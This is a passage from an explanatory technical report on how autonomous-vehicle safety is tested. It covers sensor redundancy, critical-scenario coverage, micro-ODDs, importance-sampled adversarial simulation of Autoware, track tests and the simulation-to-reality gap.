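where c is 1 if the systems fail independently and larger if they tend to fail together. With p = 10⁻⁵ and c = 1, the result is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which meets the paper's target of one such failure in a billion hours. Testers could then check each system on roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of a billion.

This saving depends heavily on the two sensors failing independently. Suppose one in ten of the camera's misses has a cause, such as heavy spray, that makes the lidar miss the same object. The sensors would then fail together once in a million hours, a thousand times too often. The RSS paper argues that bad weather affects them differently, because a camera tends to miss objects while a lidar tends to report objects that aren't there. That is plausible, but confirming it by counting joint failures would again take about a billion hours of data.

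### Letting a few hard tests stand for many easy ones

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist and 2007 Turing Award winner, argues that engineers have no valid coverage criterion for autonomous vehicles. With conventional software, testers can check that they have run every line or branch of the code. A neural network has no comparable parts that engineers can interpret, so they cannot tell which aspects of its behaviour the tests have exercised. A coverage score for a list of scenarios does not solve this, because it measures the list rather than the system.

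Engineers often deal with such systems by testing the worst case. Li, Sifakis and colleagues call driving test A at least as "critical", or hard, as test B if every manoeuvre that is safe in A would also be safe in B. A system that passes A has therefore found a manoeuvre that would also be safe in B.

Suppose an ADS has stopped 16 metres before the point where its path crosses a priority road. Another car is approaching on that road at the speed limit of 15 m/s, and a stationary car blocks the lane beyond the crossing point. If the ADS accelerates at 2 m/s², it reaches the crossing point in 4 seconds at 8 m/s. Braking at 4 m/s², it needs another 8 metres to stop. Ignoring the lengths of the cars, the ADS can go safely only if the approaching car is at least 15 × 4 = 60 metres away and the stationary car is at least 8 metres beyond the crossing point. The hardest test in which it can safely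 go sets both distances to these minimums.

If the ADS passes this test and behaves consistently, it should also pass with any pair of distances at least as large as those tested, such as 80 and 20 metres, so one test can cover infinitely many cases. The other cars have right of way in these tests, so the testers can fix those cars' movements in advance and calculate whether a safe manoeuvre exists.

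Many programs that generate difficult tests skip that calculation and count unavoidable crashes as failures. Li and colleagues cite a manual review of 192 crashes produced by one such program, AV-Fuzzer, which attributed 151 of them to the other vehicles. Tests can also be too easy. If two cars approach a merge at the same steady speed, and their distances from it differ by more than 10 metres, they may pass safely even if the ADS has not detected the other car.

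### Systems that pass the hard test and fail the easy one

Li and colleagues applied their method in simulation to eight openly available driving systems. Apollo, Autoware, Carla and LGSVL have separate modules for tasks such as perception and planning. InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive are end-to-end systems, in which a neural network does most of the processing that turns sensor data into driving decisions. The tests covered merging, changing lanes, and crossing junctions with yield signs or traffic lights.

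| Failure | Systems affected | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Going when the gap is too small | All eight | Up to 71.5% of tests (Transfuser at yield signs) |
| Failing an easier test after passing a harder one | Apollo and all four end-to-end systems | 1.7% to 7.3% of tests, in the manoeuvres affected |
| Waiting needlessly when there is room to go | Apollo | 12.7% of merging tests |
| Failing from a given starting state, whatever the gaps | All except Apollo and InterFuser | In some manoeuvres, from every starting state tried |

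The testers concentrated on difficult gaps, so these percentages are not crash rates for ordinary traffic. They do not measure the safety of commercial robotaxis either, because the study did not test them. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (2025), a companion study, also found that the end-to-end systems sometimes left the road or took the wrong route.

The failures on easier tests damage the method most, because they contradict the assumption that lets one hard test stand in for many others. Five of the eight systems had such failures, including all four end-to-end systems. LMDrive also reacted to a car that should not have mattered. It merged ahead of a car 35 metres from the merge point, but waited when the testers added a second car behind the first, at 45 metres.

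Li and colleagues also tested whether a system that completes a manoeuvre would still complete it if it started partway through. Conventional coverage methods rely on this to count a single successful run as a test of every state along the way. Seven of the eight systems failed the check for braking and all eight failed it for acceleration. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop when it began braking at 27.5 m/s than when it passed through that speed while braking from 30 m/s.

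Li and colleagues recommend designing systems to be consistent from the start. Braking at a constant rate, for example, gives the same result from any point along the way. They find it hard to imagine how to guarantee that an end-to-end network will always pass the easier of two tests. Developers could still search for inconsistencies, but they would have to run many of the easier tests that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

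### The objection to billions of simulated miles

Sifakis applied the same reasoning to company mileage claims in an October 2026 interview with the Chinese business outlet Yicai (肖, 2026, *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*, "A conversation with Turing Award winner Sifakis"). He said some American companies claim 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident. He called this claim technically spurious because simulated miles mean little unless the company relates them to real driving and states the weather, road conditions and vehicle set-up. He added that without a coverage criterion, nobody has a scientific basis for declaring a robotaxi safe.

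Sifakis is right about simulated miles, since a billion easy miles in a simulator may contain very few difficult situations. His broader conclusion goes too far, because a large, representative sample of real driving can establish an upper limit for the crash rate without a list of every situation. He also has a commercial connection to the subject. In June 2026 he became chief scientific adviser to the AI centre of CaoCao Mobility, a Chinese ride-hailing company that plans to run 100,000 robotaxis by 2030.

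### Validating the domain in small pieces

Koopman, Osyk and Weast proposed dividing the ODD into "micro-ODDs" to make RSS practical. Each micro-ODD has narrow limits, such as dry, level road at 54 to 56 mph, and engineers prove that the car is safe under the worst conditions within those limits. The car can then keep a 40-metre gap on dry tarmac without allowing for ice. A company could start with a slow, cautious vehicle and permit faster driving as it validates more micro-ODDs.

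In *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, Schäfer and Cichon tried the approach on a simulated shunting locomotive in a Munich rail yard. They limited the ODD to one route in clear weather between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m., and divided the route into four sections of increasingly complex track layout. They used plain cubes with sides of up to 3 metres as obstacles, instead of listing possible ones such as people and animals. The locomotive's software, KaITrain, had to stop for a cube on its own track and drive past one on a neighbouring track.

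The 56 test runs exposed several faults. The software reliably detected cubes with sides of up to 1.5 metres but missed those of 2.5 and 3 metres, the larger of which was roughly the size of a freight wagon. The default settings for grouping lidar points did not work for large objects. The locomotive also stopped for cubes on the next track, because its digital map described 1.5 km of curving track with only 27 points. On an empty track, it drove past its destination because nobody had programmed it to stop there.

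Small, simple sections made these faults easy to find and explain. Using cubes also avoids having to predict every kind of object, but it assumes that real obstacles are about as easy to detect. A ladder sticking out over a pickup's tailgate reflects far fewer lidar points than a solid cube, so a system could pass every cube test and still miss the ladder.

### Why the pieces do not simply add up

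A vehicle that is safe within each micro-ODD may still be unsafe when it moves from one to another. A car following 40.5 metres behind another at 25 m/s is safe on dry tarmac. If it then reaches ice while the front car still has good grip, it needs a gap of 695 metres. Both proofs are correct, but the car enters the icy micro-ODD in a state the second proof does not cover. It has to slow down beforehand, which is why Koopman and colleagues suggest switching to a more cautious micro-ODD before a bridge in near-freezing weather.

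The car also has to identify which micro-ODD it is in. Koopman and colleagues accept that this remains probabilistic, because sensors and weather reports can be wrong. Dividing the ODD separates this uncertainty from the proofs but does not remove it. If the car misclassifies ice as wet tarmac, it will rely on a proof that does not cover ice.

Engineers can combine safety results for separate parts of the domain only if the vehicle always leaves one part in a state from which they have shown the next to be safe. The RSS proof meets this condition for following distances because each step begins with a safe gap. The condition is much harder to meet for a system like Apollo, whose stopping distance depends on what it was doing a moment earlier. Testing the second half of a manoeuvre separately does not show how such a system will perform it after the first half.

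Dividing the ODD also increases the testing required if the evidence for each piece is statistical. If each of 100 pieces needed its own failure-free test against the human death rate, the total distance required would rise from 275 million miles to 27.5 billion.

Sifakis estimates that driving involves about 15 manoeuvres. He says engineers can verify each one separately but must then verify the combinations, which is harder. Fifteen manoeuvres form 225 ordered pairs and 3,375 sequences of three, before testers vary the speed, weather or other traffic.

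## Simulation that makes rare dangerous events frequent

Simulated miles are cheap and endanger nobody, but crashes are about as rare in a simulation of ordinary traffic as they are on the road, so estimating their rate takes about as many miles. If a vehicle crashes 3 times per million miles, estimating that rate to within 20% at 95% confidence takes 96 crashes, or about 32 million simulated miles.

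If the driving software runs in real time at 25 mph, a thousand simulators would need 53 days to cover that distance. A large company can do this. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) puts Waymo's total at 15 billion simulated miles. But the company would have to repeat the run for each new software version, and measuring a death rate with the same precision would take the same simulators about 40 years.

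Scenario tests skip the uneventful miles, but *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) points out that they give no reliable crash rate because they do not follow the proportions of real traffic. Importance sampling avoids this problem by making dangerous events much more common in the simulation and then correcting the results for the change.

### Weighting each crash

Let x be one simulated drive, including everything the other road users do. Its probability in real traffic is p(x), and c(x) is 1 if the drive ends in a crash and 0 if it does not. The crash rate per drive is

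μ = Σ p(x) c(x)

Testers can choose another distribution, q(x), in which dangerous drives are more common. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

μ = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × c(x)

This is the average, over drives sampled from q, of c(x) multiplied by a weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x). So the testers run n drives from q, add up the weights of those that crash, and divide by n. A crash that is a thousand times more likely under q than under p counts as a thousandth of a crash.

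For example, suppose an ADS meets one cut-in per mile, and one cut-in in 10,000 is dangerously close. It crashes in 3% of the close ones and in none of the others, so its true crash rate is 0.0001 × 0.03, or 3 crashes per million miles. The testers put a close cut-in in half of the simulated miles and leave the other half as ordinary traffic. A close cut-in now has a probability of about 0.5 instead of 0.0001, so its weight is 0.0002.

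In 6,400 simulated miles, the ADS meets about 3,200 close cut-ins and crashes 96 times. The raw crash rate is 1.5% per mile, which is wildly wrong, but the weighted rate is

96 × 0.0002 / 6,400 = 0.000003

or 3 per million miles. The testers have the same 96 crashes, and about the same precision, from one five-thousandth of the distance.

### A precise wrong answer

The method depends on testers knowing roughly which situations are dangerous. Suppose the same ADS has a second weakness they don't know about. It crashes 60% of the time when a lorry ahead sheds its load, which happens once in 100,000 miles. This adds 6 crashes per million miles, so the true rate is 9.

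Because the testers replaced half of the ordinary miles with close cut-ins, a shed load now appears only once in 200,000 simulated miles. In 6,400 miles, the chance that it causes no crash is about 98%. In that case, the testers would report 3 crashes per million miles, give or take 20%, when the true figure is three times as high. Their results would not reveal the mistake, because the margin of error is calculated only from the crashes they saw.

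In the other 2% of cases, a single shed-load crash, with a weight of 2, would raise the estimate by more than 300 per million miles. These occasional jumps would bring the average over many repetitions to the correct 9 per million. Statisticians call such a method unbiased, but that helps little if someone runs the test only once. If q gave shed loads a probability of zero, even the average would be wrong.

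The ideal q would contain only drives that crash, in proportion to how often they occur in real traffic. Every crash would then have weight μ, so a single drive would give μ exactly. Building that distribution requires knowing every way the vehicle can crash, so testers approximate it using a surrogate model, a simple stand-in for the vehicle's driving software.

A poor surrogate caused this kind of failure in an experiment by Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), reported in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*. They simulated a vehicle overtaking two others and chose the dangerous events using a surrogate that drove more cautiously than the vehicle under test. Some situations in which the vehicle would crash looked safe for the surrogate, so the simulation rarely included them, and the estimate never reached the true crash rate.

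The researchers corrected this by combining three surrogates with normal, aggressive and cautious driving styles. The estimates for three vehicles then agreed with ordinary simulation and needed 27 to 36 times fewer tests. Adjusting the mixture for each vehicle reduced the number further, to 43 to 46 times fewer tests than ordinary simulation. However, the researchers could recognise the original failure only because they had also measured the rate by ordinary simulation, which took 123 million tests for that vehicle. A tester who uses importance sampling to avoid such a run has no true rate to check the estimate against.

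### Simulating ordinary drivers

Importance sampling also requires p, the probability of each event in real traffic. A research group led by Henry Liu at the University of Michigan and Shuo Feng, now at Tsinghua University, estimates p by building a naturalistic driving environment, a simulation whose road users behave like real ones and crash as often. Liu and Feng also described the curse of rarity, and the method is their main response to it.

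For their 2021 motorway simulation, Feng and colleagues used recordings from instrumented cars in Michigan. They kept data from dry roads in daylight at speeds of 20 to 40 metres per second (about 45 to 90 mph), which left more than 186 million data points and about 14,000 lane changes. They reduced driving to 33 possible actions: a lane change to the left, a lane change to the right, and 31 levels of acceleration or braking. For each situation, such as following a car 30 metres ahead at the same speed, they counted how often real drivers chose each action.

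Every second, each simulated driver picks an action at random according to those frequencies. Over about 20,000 km of simulated driving, the resulting speeds and gaps closely matched those in the recordings. The crash rates apply only to the conditions in the data, so this environment cannot show how often a vehicle would crash in rain or after dark.

City traffic needed a different approach. The group's later simulator, TeraSim, uses standard models of how drivers follow other cars and change lanes, but the drivers in these models are designed not to crash. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore add human error. At each step, every simulated driver has a small chance of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while, which can cause a dangerous cut-in or a failure to yield at a roundabout.

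The researchers tune the errors until each type of crash is about as common as in official records. If A(k,i) is the share of crash type k that error i accounts for, and I(i) is the factor by which they change that error's probability, the predicted frequency of crash type k is

R(k) = A(k,1) I(1) + A(k,2) I(2) + …

They choose the factors that bring these predictions closest to the real frequencies, run the simulation again, and repeat. Each factor must stay between 0.5 and 2 in each round, because crashes rise in proportion to errors only when the changes are small. The tuned simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records.

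### Turning one driver dangerous at the right moment

The next step is to make the other drivers more dangerous without making the weights useless. A drive's weight is the product of the weights of all the actions the testers altered. If they altered a hundred actions slightly, so that each had a weight of 0.9 or 1.1, the drive's weight could be anywhere from 0.00003 to 14,000. A few drives with enormous weights would then dominate the estimate.

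Feng and Liu's group avoids this by altering very few actions. Most crashes involve only one or two vehicles, and those accounted for 91.5% of deaths in US crashes in 2018. At each moment, the simulator therefore looks for the single driver who poses the greatest danger to the ADS. It scores every action u that a driver could take in the current situation s:

criticality = P(u | s) × P(crash | s, u)

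The first factor is how often real drivers take that action, and the second is the surrogate's predicted chance that the action leads to a crash with the ADS. A driver's total is the sum of the scores for all of that driver's possible actions.

Suppose a car in the next lane has a 1 in 1,000 chance of cutting in during the next second, and the surrogate predicts a crash in 10% of such cases. The car's score is 0.001 × 0.1, or 0.0001. A lorry further back is twenty times as likely to change lanes, but it scores zero because it cannot hit the ADS by doing so. The simulator therefore alters only the car's behaviour. If every vehicle scores zero, the simulator alters none of them.

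Half the time, the chosen driver picks an action with its natural frequency. The other half, the driver picks among the dangerous actions in proportion to their criticality. Cutting in is this driver's only dangerous action, so its probability rises from 0.001 to about 0.5, and its weight is about 0.002. If the driver stays in the lane, the weight is 2. Every other driver behaves naturally and contributes a factor of 1 to the weight.

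The result is a naturalistic and adversarial driving environment. In the motorway study, the simulator altered about six actions per mile, or 1.5% to 1.7% of the actions nearby vehicles took.

### Training on the critical moments

The simulator also has to predict which actions lead to a crash, possibly many seconds later. The group does this with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through repeated trials that end in a reward, here 1 if the ADS crashes and 0 otherwise. In 2021, the researchers used it to learn how dangerous each action is when one car follows another, and worked out the danger in other situations from those results. They kept the probability of choosing a dangerous action fixed.

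A neural network could adjust that probability to the traffic around the ADS, but the curse of rarity would make ordinary reinforcement learning very slow, because even a drive that ends in a crash consists mostly of moments unrelated to the crash. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) addressed this by training the networks that choose manoeuvres only on data from safety-critical moments (Michigan Engineering, 2023).

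The method deletes the uncritical moments from each simulated drive and joins the remaining ones together. If a drive lasts 1,000 seconds and ends in a crash, but only 4 of those seconds are critical, the program learns from those 4 alone. The crash then strongly affects what the program learns about them, because its effect isn't spread across hundreds of irrelevant seconds.

Yang and colleagues proved that a simplified version of dense reinforcement learning converges on the correct crash probabilities. Skipping a moment from which no crash can follow does not affect the result, because the correct value for that moment is zero and the program starts with that value. But the proof assumes that the surrogates identify every critical moment. If they miss one, the program never learns about it, so a poor surrogate is still a danger even though dense reinforcement learning speeds up the search.

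### Speed-ups in the early studies

In the 2021 study, the researchers tested two simple driving programs on a simulated motorway. The first combined standard models of human driving, and the second was trained with deep reinforcement learning. Each test covered 400 metres, and they ran enough tests to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%.

| | Standard driver models | Learned driver |
|---|---|---|
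| Average distance between crashes | 513,000 miles | 1.54 million miles |
| Tests needed in ordinary traffic | 43.9 million | 141 million |
| Tests needed in adversarial traffic | 87,400 | 23,200 |
| Speed-up | About 500 times | About 6,000 times |

Human drivers on American motorways average about 479,000 miles between crashes, so the first program was about as safe as a human driver and the second was safer. The speed-up was larger for the safer program, and testers need it most for safer programs.

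The learned driver crashed in 4.6% of its adversarial tests, nearly 300,000 times its rate in ordinary traffic. After weighting, the rates of all five types of crash matched those from ordinary simulation to within the precision of the test. This is good evidence that the weighting works, at least for simple programs that receive exact positions and speeds. The first program was an especially easy case, because the surrogate used the same driver models.

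The speed-up also depended on the settings. When the researchers repeated the experiment ten times with each of three settings, the average number of tests the learned driver needed ranged from 2,270 to 9,400, which implies speed-ups of 15,000 to 62,000 times. The 2023 study, which used dense reinforcement learning, reported speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times.

### The Autoware study

In October 2026, the group published *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which assessed Autoware.Universe, a complete open-source driving system. The tests covered the 30 mph city ODD introduced earlier, which is limited to daytime and sunny or cloudy weather. The simulated roads copied Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site, and included six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts.

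The first part of the assessment, which resembled a driving test, used 783 test cases to cover 14 behavioural competencies, such as responding to a cut-in or making a right turn. The researchers graded most cases by how hard the ADS would have to brake, accelerate or steer to avoid a crash, and left out the trivial and impossible ones. They ran each case three times, and the ADS failed a competency if it collided even once.

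Autoware passed 6 of the 14. It handled cut-ins, following another car, a vehicle drifting over from a lane in the same direction, pedestrians at a crosswalk, a stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane, and traffic lights. It failed the other eight:

| Failed competency | Cases | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
| Oncoming vehicle drifting into the lane | 51 | 71% |
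| Another vehicle turning left across its path | 99 | 56% |
| Vehicle merging into a roundabout ahead of it | 74 | 46% |
| Turning right | 37 | 32% |
| Merging into a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Another vehicle turning right into its path | 72 | 3% |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 3% |

The researchers chose more of the difficult cases, so these percentages are not crash rates for ordinary driving. A pass means only that the car hit nothing. Autoware passed the traffic light test although it stopped beyond the line every time, by a median of about a metre. In a third of the runs with a partly blocked lane, it drove past the stopped vehicle without stopping, once with 24 centimetres to spare.

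The set of passes is not very stable either. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, also reported six passes, but in that version Autoware failed the cut-in test and passed the left turn across traffic and the roundabout merge. The researchers changed some of the test cases between versions, including the number of left turns, which rose from 53 to 91.

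The second part measured a crash rate. Autoware started about 3,500 laps of a route through the simulated site and drove each until it crashed or finished. This took 936 hours on several cloud computers with 36 processor cores each. After weighting, the estimate was 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate of 3.00 per million miles.

To produce crashes often enough, the simulator multiplied the probability of each predicted collision by 3,000. According to the 2025 version, the researchers capped the result at 0.1 for collisions at junctions and 0.01 elsewhere. Without the caps, junction crashes, the most common kind, would have ended many laps before the car reached the roundabouts. Multiplying and capping the probabilities is simpler than using a network trained by dense reinforcement learning.

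### How much the crash rate proves

The gap between Autoware and human drivers is too large to be due to chance, although its exact size is uncertain. Official records omit many minor collisions, while the simulator counts every contact, but even if the human crash rate were doubled to allow for this, Autoware's would still be about 500 times as high. In March 2025, Sun and colleagues published a different estimate for Autoware of 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, based on about 6,000 laps and also using 936 hours of computing. That is about 2,000 times the human rate they used for comparison, 1.86 crashes per million miles.

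The crash rate reflects only part of the driving system, because the researchers bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave the rest of the system the exact positions of other road users. The simulation therefore could not include a crash caused by the cameras missing a pedestrian. The 2025 version, which reports the same crash rate, also excluded laps on which the car became stuck.

The study also does not show that the method can measure the crash rate of a safe vehicle. It says that adversarial traffic speeds up testing by "orders of magnitude", but gives no measured speed-up for Autoware. Autoware crashed so often that ordinary simulation would have needed only about 32,000 miles to estimate its crash rate to within 20%. A robotaxi as safe as a human driver would need a thousand times that distance, and its remaining crashes would probably be harder to predict. The simulator's surrogate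 is a model of human driving, so it may not reveal situations that a person could handle but the robotaxi could not. The 2021 study measured human-level crash rates, but only for simple driving programs.

The evidence is stronger on finding faults. The laps exposed three problems that the researchers had not designed a test for:

- When another car edged into a small roundabout, Autoware planned a new path around it and then got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in particular positions. The researchers reported the fault, and Autoware's developers fixed it.
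- When Autoware had right of way, it did not slow down for an aggressive driver who was clearly not going to yield. It reacted only once the other car was in its path, which caused several crashes.
- While turning left on a green light, Autoware stopped in the junction for a car approaching from the side. That car faced a red light, but Autoware's prediction software ignored traffic lights.

Autoware's manual already listed the third problem as a known limitation, so the developers knew about it before the testers found it. The roundabout fault is a better example of an unknown hazard, because a fixed list of merging scenarios could easily have missed those exact positions.

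Continuous driving can also combine rare events in ways that short scenarios do not. Sun and colleagues describe another Autoware crash, in which a car cut in sharply and Autoware braked to a stop. That car drove away, but Autoware set off again so slowly that an inattentive driver hit it from behind. Autoware would have passed a cut-in scenario that ended once the first car had gone.

### Searching for failures without measuring a rate

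Many test programs look for crashes without trying to estimate how often they occur. A well-known method is adaptive stress testing, which Koren, Alsaif and colleagues applied to autonomous vehicles in 2018. It controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as a pedestrian's movements or errors in the sensor readings, and uses reinforcement learning to find the most probable sequence that ends in a crash. If u₁, u₂, … uₜ are the disturbances, the program tries to maximise

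log P(u₁) + log P(u₂) + … + log P(uₜ)

among the sequences that lead to a crash. This steers it away from absurd failures, such as a pedestrian who sprints at the car from a hundred metres away, and towards ones that might happen on a real road.

Testers cannot infer the vehicle's crash rate from the share of tests that crash. If one search program finds 50 crashes in 2,000 tests and a better one finds 500, the vehicle is equally safe in both cases. Each program keeps changing its tests in response to earlier results. It does not record how much more often it tries each event than the event occurs in real traffic, so the testers cannot calculate the weights.

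Search methods can calculate the probability of a single crash sequence, but this is a poor estimate of the total probability of a crash. A sequence of 20 disturbances, each with a probability of 0.1, has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Billions of slightly different sequences may end in the same crash, and the search does not count them. A search that finds no crash is also inconclusive, because it may have missed the sequences that cause one.

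Developers still have good reasons to use these methods. To fix a fault, an engineer needs an example of it more than an estimate of its frequency, and a search can concentrate on finding examples. Engineers need to check the results, since most of the crashes that AV-Fuzzer produced were the other vehicles' fault. A failure search can also improve a later rate estimate. If a search had shown that the ADS in the earlier example crashes when a lorry sheds its load, the testers could have made shed loads more common in q and measured the correct rate of 9 crashes per million miles.

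## Track tests and whether simulation matches the real road

A simulated crash rate applies to the road only if the simulated brakes, tyres and sensors behave like real ones. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call the difference between a simulated test and its real counterpart the "reality gap" in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. If the simulator is easier than reality, a car can pass tests that it would fail on the road, and its developers become too confident. If the simulator is harder, engineers waste time on failures that never happen outside it. Developers look for both kinds of error by driving a real car on a closed track.

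### What track tests are for

On a track, engineers can repeat a dangerous event with a real vehicle without putting the public at risk. The tyre grip, brake delay and camera glare are real, so engineers don't have to model them.

The software may also change before it runs in the car. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, reports that practitioners shrink their neural networks to fit the vehicle's computer, for example by storing numbers less precisely or removing connections. They then repeat their simulated tests, but the results still do not always hold in the vehicle.

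Track tests can also reveal physical effects that a simulator models poorly. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a car that turned less sharply on the track than in simulation, possibly because the simulator did not accurately reproduce a slight uphill slope.

### What a track cannot supply

Track tests are slow. In the same experiment, about eight people needed half a day to set up one scenario, in which a pedestrian hesitates while crossing the road, and another half a day to run it about 25 times. At 25 runs a day, testing the 84,672 versions of the city-street cut-in would take more than nine years.

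The equipment also limits the choice of tests. A motorised platform pulled the pedestrian dummy across the road, but it could not start automatically at a set time or distance, so someone had to start it by hand when a countdown ended. The testers skipped some of the unsafe cases they had found in simulation because those were harder to reproduce with this equipment.

Most tracks have to wait for bad weather, although a few can make their own. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, describe several sites with artificial rain, including CARISSMA, which can produce about 104 mm an hour, and PAVIN, which can also make fog. The rain that falls is often lighter than the setting suggests:

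| Site | Setting (mm per hour) | Measured average (mm per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA | 10 | 8.7 |
| CARISSMA | 25 | 17.4 |
| CARISSMA | 50 | 31.2 |
| PAVIN | 17 | 19 |
| PAVIN | 50 | 39 |
| PAVIN | 101 | 83 |
| PAVIN | 175 | 139 |

A developer who tests at the 50 mm setting and then includes 50 mm of rain in the ODD may therefore have tested the car in only 31 mm. Artificial rain is also uneven. Xia and colleagues measured it at 45 points in a 2.4 by 7.2 metre area and found that two paths through the same shower were equivalent to 11.5 and 8.3 mm of real rain an hour.

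The size and spacing of the drops matter as well. In one experiment that Xia and colleagues cite, a lidar received fewer reflections from its target as the rain grew heavier, but the number rose again at the highest setting, 120 mm an hour. The experimenters attributed the increase to changes in the nozzles and the resulting spray. Without that explanation, a tester might have concluded that the lidar worked better at 120 mm an hour than in somewhat lighter rain.

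Dense traffic is hard to reproduce on a track because it needs many moving vehicles, and robots carrying dummies can replace only a few of them. Track tests also miss rare objects that nobody thought to bring. A track is therefore better at exposing unknown faults in the vehicle than unknown hazards on the road.

### The physical tests at Mcity

In their October 2026 study, Liu and colleagues followed their simulated tests of Autoware with a few physical tests at Mcity. They had limited resources and wanted to show that their method works on a track, so they did not try to assess either vehicle fully.

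One vehicle was a Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, which a human driver must supervise. The researchers tested how it responded to an oncoming car turning left across its path and to a child crossing away from a crosswalk. A dummy car and a dummy child rode on robotic platforms low enough for the Tesla to drive over. Precise satellite positioning on the Tesla and the platforms let the researchers start each event at the planned distance and speed. The test system sent the Tesla no information, so it had to detect the dummies with its own sensors.

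The Tesla drove at about 20 mph and passed all ten cases. Each competency had five cases, with at least one at each level of risk. Autoware had failed both competencies in simulation, but it faced 99 left-turn cases and 33 pedestrian cases, so the results do not show how much better the Tesla is. Ten passes are also weak evidence of a low failure rate, because even if the cases were a random sample of such encounters, a car that failed 26% of them would have a 5% chance of passing all ten.

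The other vehicle was a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware. It drove alone on the track while a simulator surrounded it with virtual cars that reacted to its movements. As in the simulation, the researchers bypassed Autoware's perception software. Over several laps, the Lincoln had virtual crashes of kinds they had already seen in simulation. In one, it was crossing a junction on a green light when a virtual car ran the red light from the side. The Lincoln slowed but still hit it.

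The test shows that Autoware's decisions also lead to crashes when a real car carries them out. Liu and colleagues don't report the number of laps or crashes, so the test does not provide a second estimate of the crash rate. It also doesn't test camera perception, although the platform could do so by adding virtual cars to the camera images.

### Why a matching crash rate does not validate the sensors

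Liu and colleagues' simulated human drivers had a crash rate of 2.93 per million miles, about 2% below the 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021. The mix of crash types was also close to Ann Arbor's. The researchers had no real-world data to compare with the simulated traffic density, speeds and waiting times at lights.

The researchers had tuned the simulated drivers' errors to official records, so the match partly confirms that the tuning worked. It also gives some reason to trust the simulator's estimate of how often other drivers create danger, which affects any crash rate the simulator produces.

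The simulated human crash rate cannot validate simulated sensors, because the simulated human drivers do not use any. The program already has the position of every vehicle. If a real camera missed one pedestrian in 1,000 and its simulated version missed none, the simulated human crash rate would still be 2.93 per million miles. To check the simulated camera, engineers need to compare what the perception software detects in real and simulated images of the same scenes.

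### How engineers validate a simulator

Engineers first drive a real car through a scenario and record where everything was and how fast it moved. They then recreate those conditions in the simulator, run the same driving software and measure how much the two results differ.

A common measure is the root mean square error. If the real car is at position xᵢ at moment i and the simulated car is at yᵢ, the error over n moments is

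√( [(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²] / n )

An average can hide a brief but dangerous difference. If two cars follow identical paths for 99 seconds and are 2 metres apart for one second, the root mean square error is only 0.2 metres. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* therefore also uses the Skorokhod metric, which measures the largest difference in position or timing. If engineers can show that this difference always stays below a known limit, some mathematical guarantees from the simulator also apply on the road.

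How much error is acceptable depends on the test. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) reports that a platform combining virtual and physical elements had larger errors in more complex scenarios, but that these were still acceptable. An error of 30 centimetres hardly matters if the car stops 3 metres from a pedestrian, but Autoware's closest pass of a stopped vehicle left only 24 centimetres, so with the same error the real car might have hit it.

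Engineers also need to state the range of conditions in which they have checked the simulator. If they compared it with a real car only on dry roads at 20 to 30 mph, they have no basis for relying on it at 50 mph or in rain. Validity also depends on what they are testing. Practitioners quoted in *In the Driver's Seat* consider some simulators adequate for testing how a car plans its path but not how it detects what is around it.

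Research on the gap often doesn't address whether a car that passes in simulation also passes in reality, the question that matters most to a tester. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 studies and found that 132 compared simulation directly with reality. Only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight reported pass rates or how often the system disengaged. Many more measured how well perception software worked on simulated images, or how closely those images resembled real ones.

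### Two measurements of the gap

The hesitating-pedestrian experiment compared simulation and track results directly. The researchers built a detailed digital copy of the GoMentum test site and ran 1,294 simulated tests of Apollo. They called a test unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres, which happened in 2% of the tests. They then chose seven cases and ran them 23 times on the track with a full-size car.

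Of the eight runs based on unsafe simulations, five were unsafe on the track, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs based on safe simulations, 14 were safe. The exception was a near miss at 1.94 metres, whereas the car had stayed 5.85 metres away in simulation. Simulation was very useful for choosing what to test, since it led the team to a real collision within a few runs.

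The simulator was much less accurate about the details. The researchers replayed four track runs in it, and the worst differences from the real paths were between 5 and 11 metres or seconds. Five replays of the same run also differed from one another by about 1 to 4 metres or seconds, so part of the variation came from the driving software or its connection to the simulator. They concluded that the simulator was not yet accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car.

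In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) tried to find out which part of the simulation causes such differences. They used a small robot car on indoor tracks with two driving systems, one that detected obstacles with lidar and one that steered directly from camera images. They tested each system in simulation, on the real car with simulated sensor data, on the real car with virtual obstacles added to real sensor data, and in fully real conditions.

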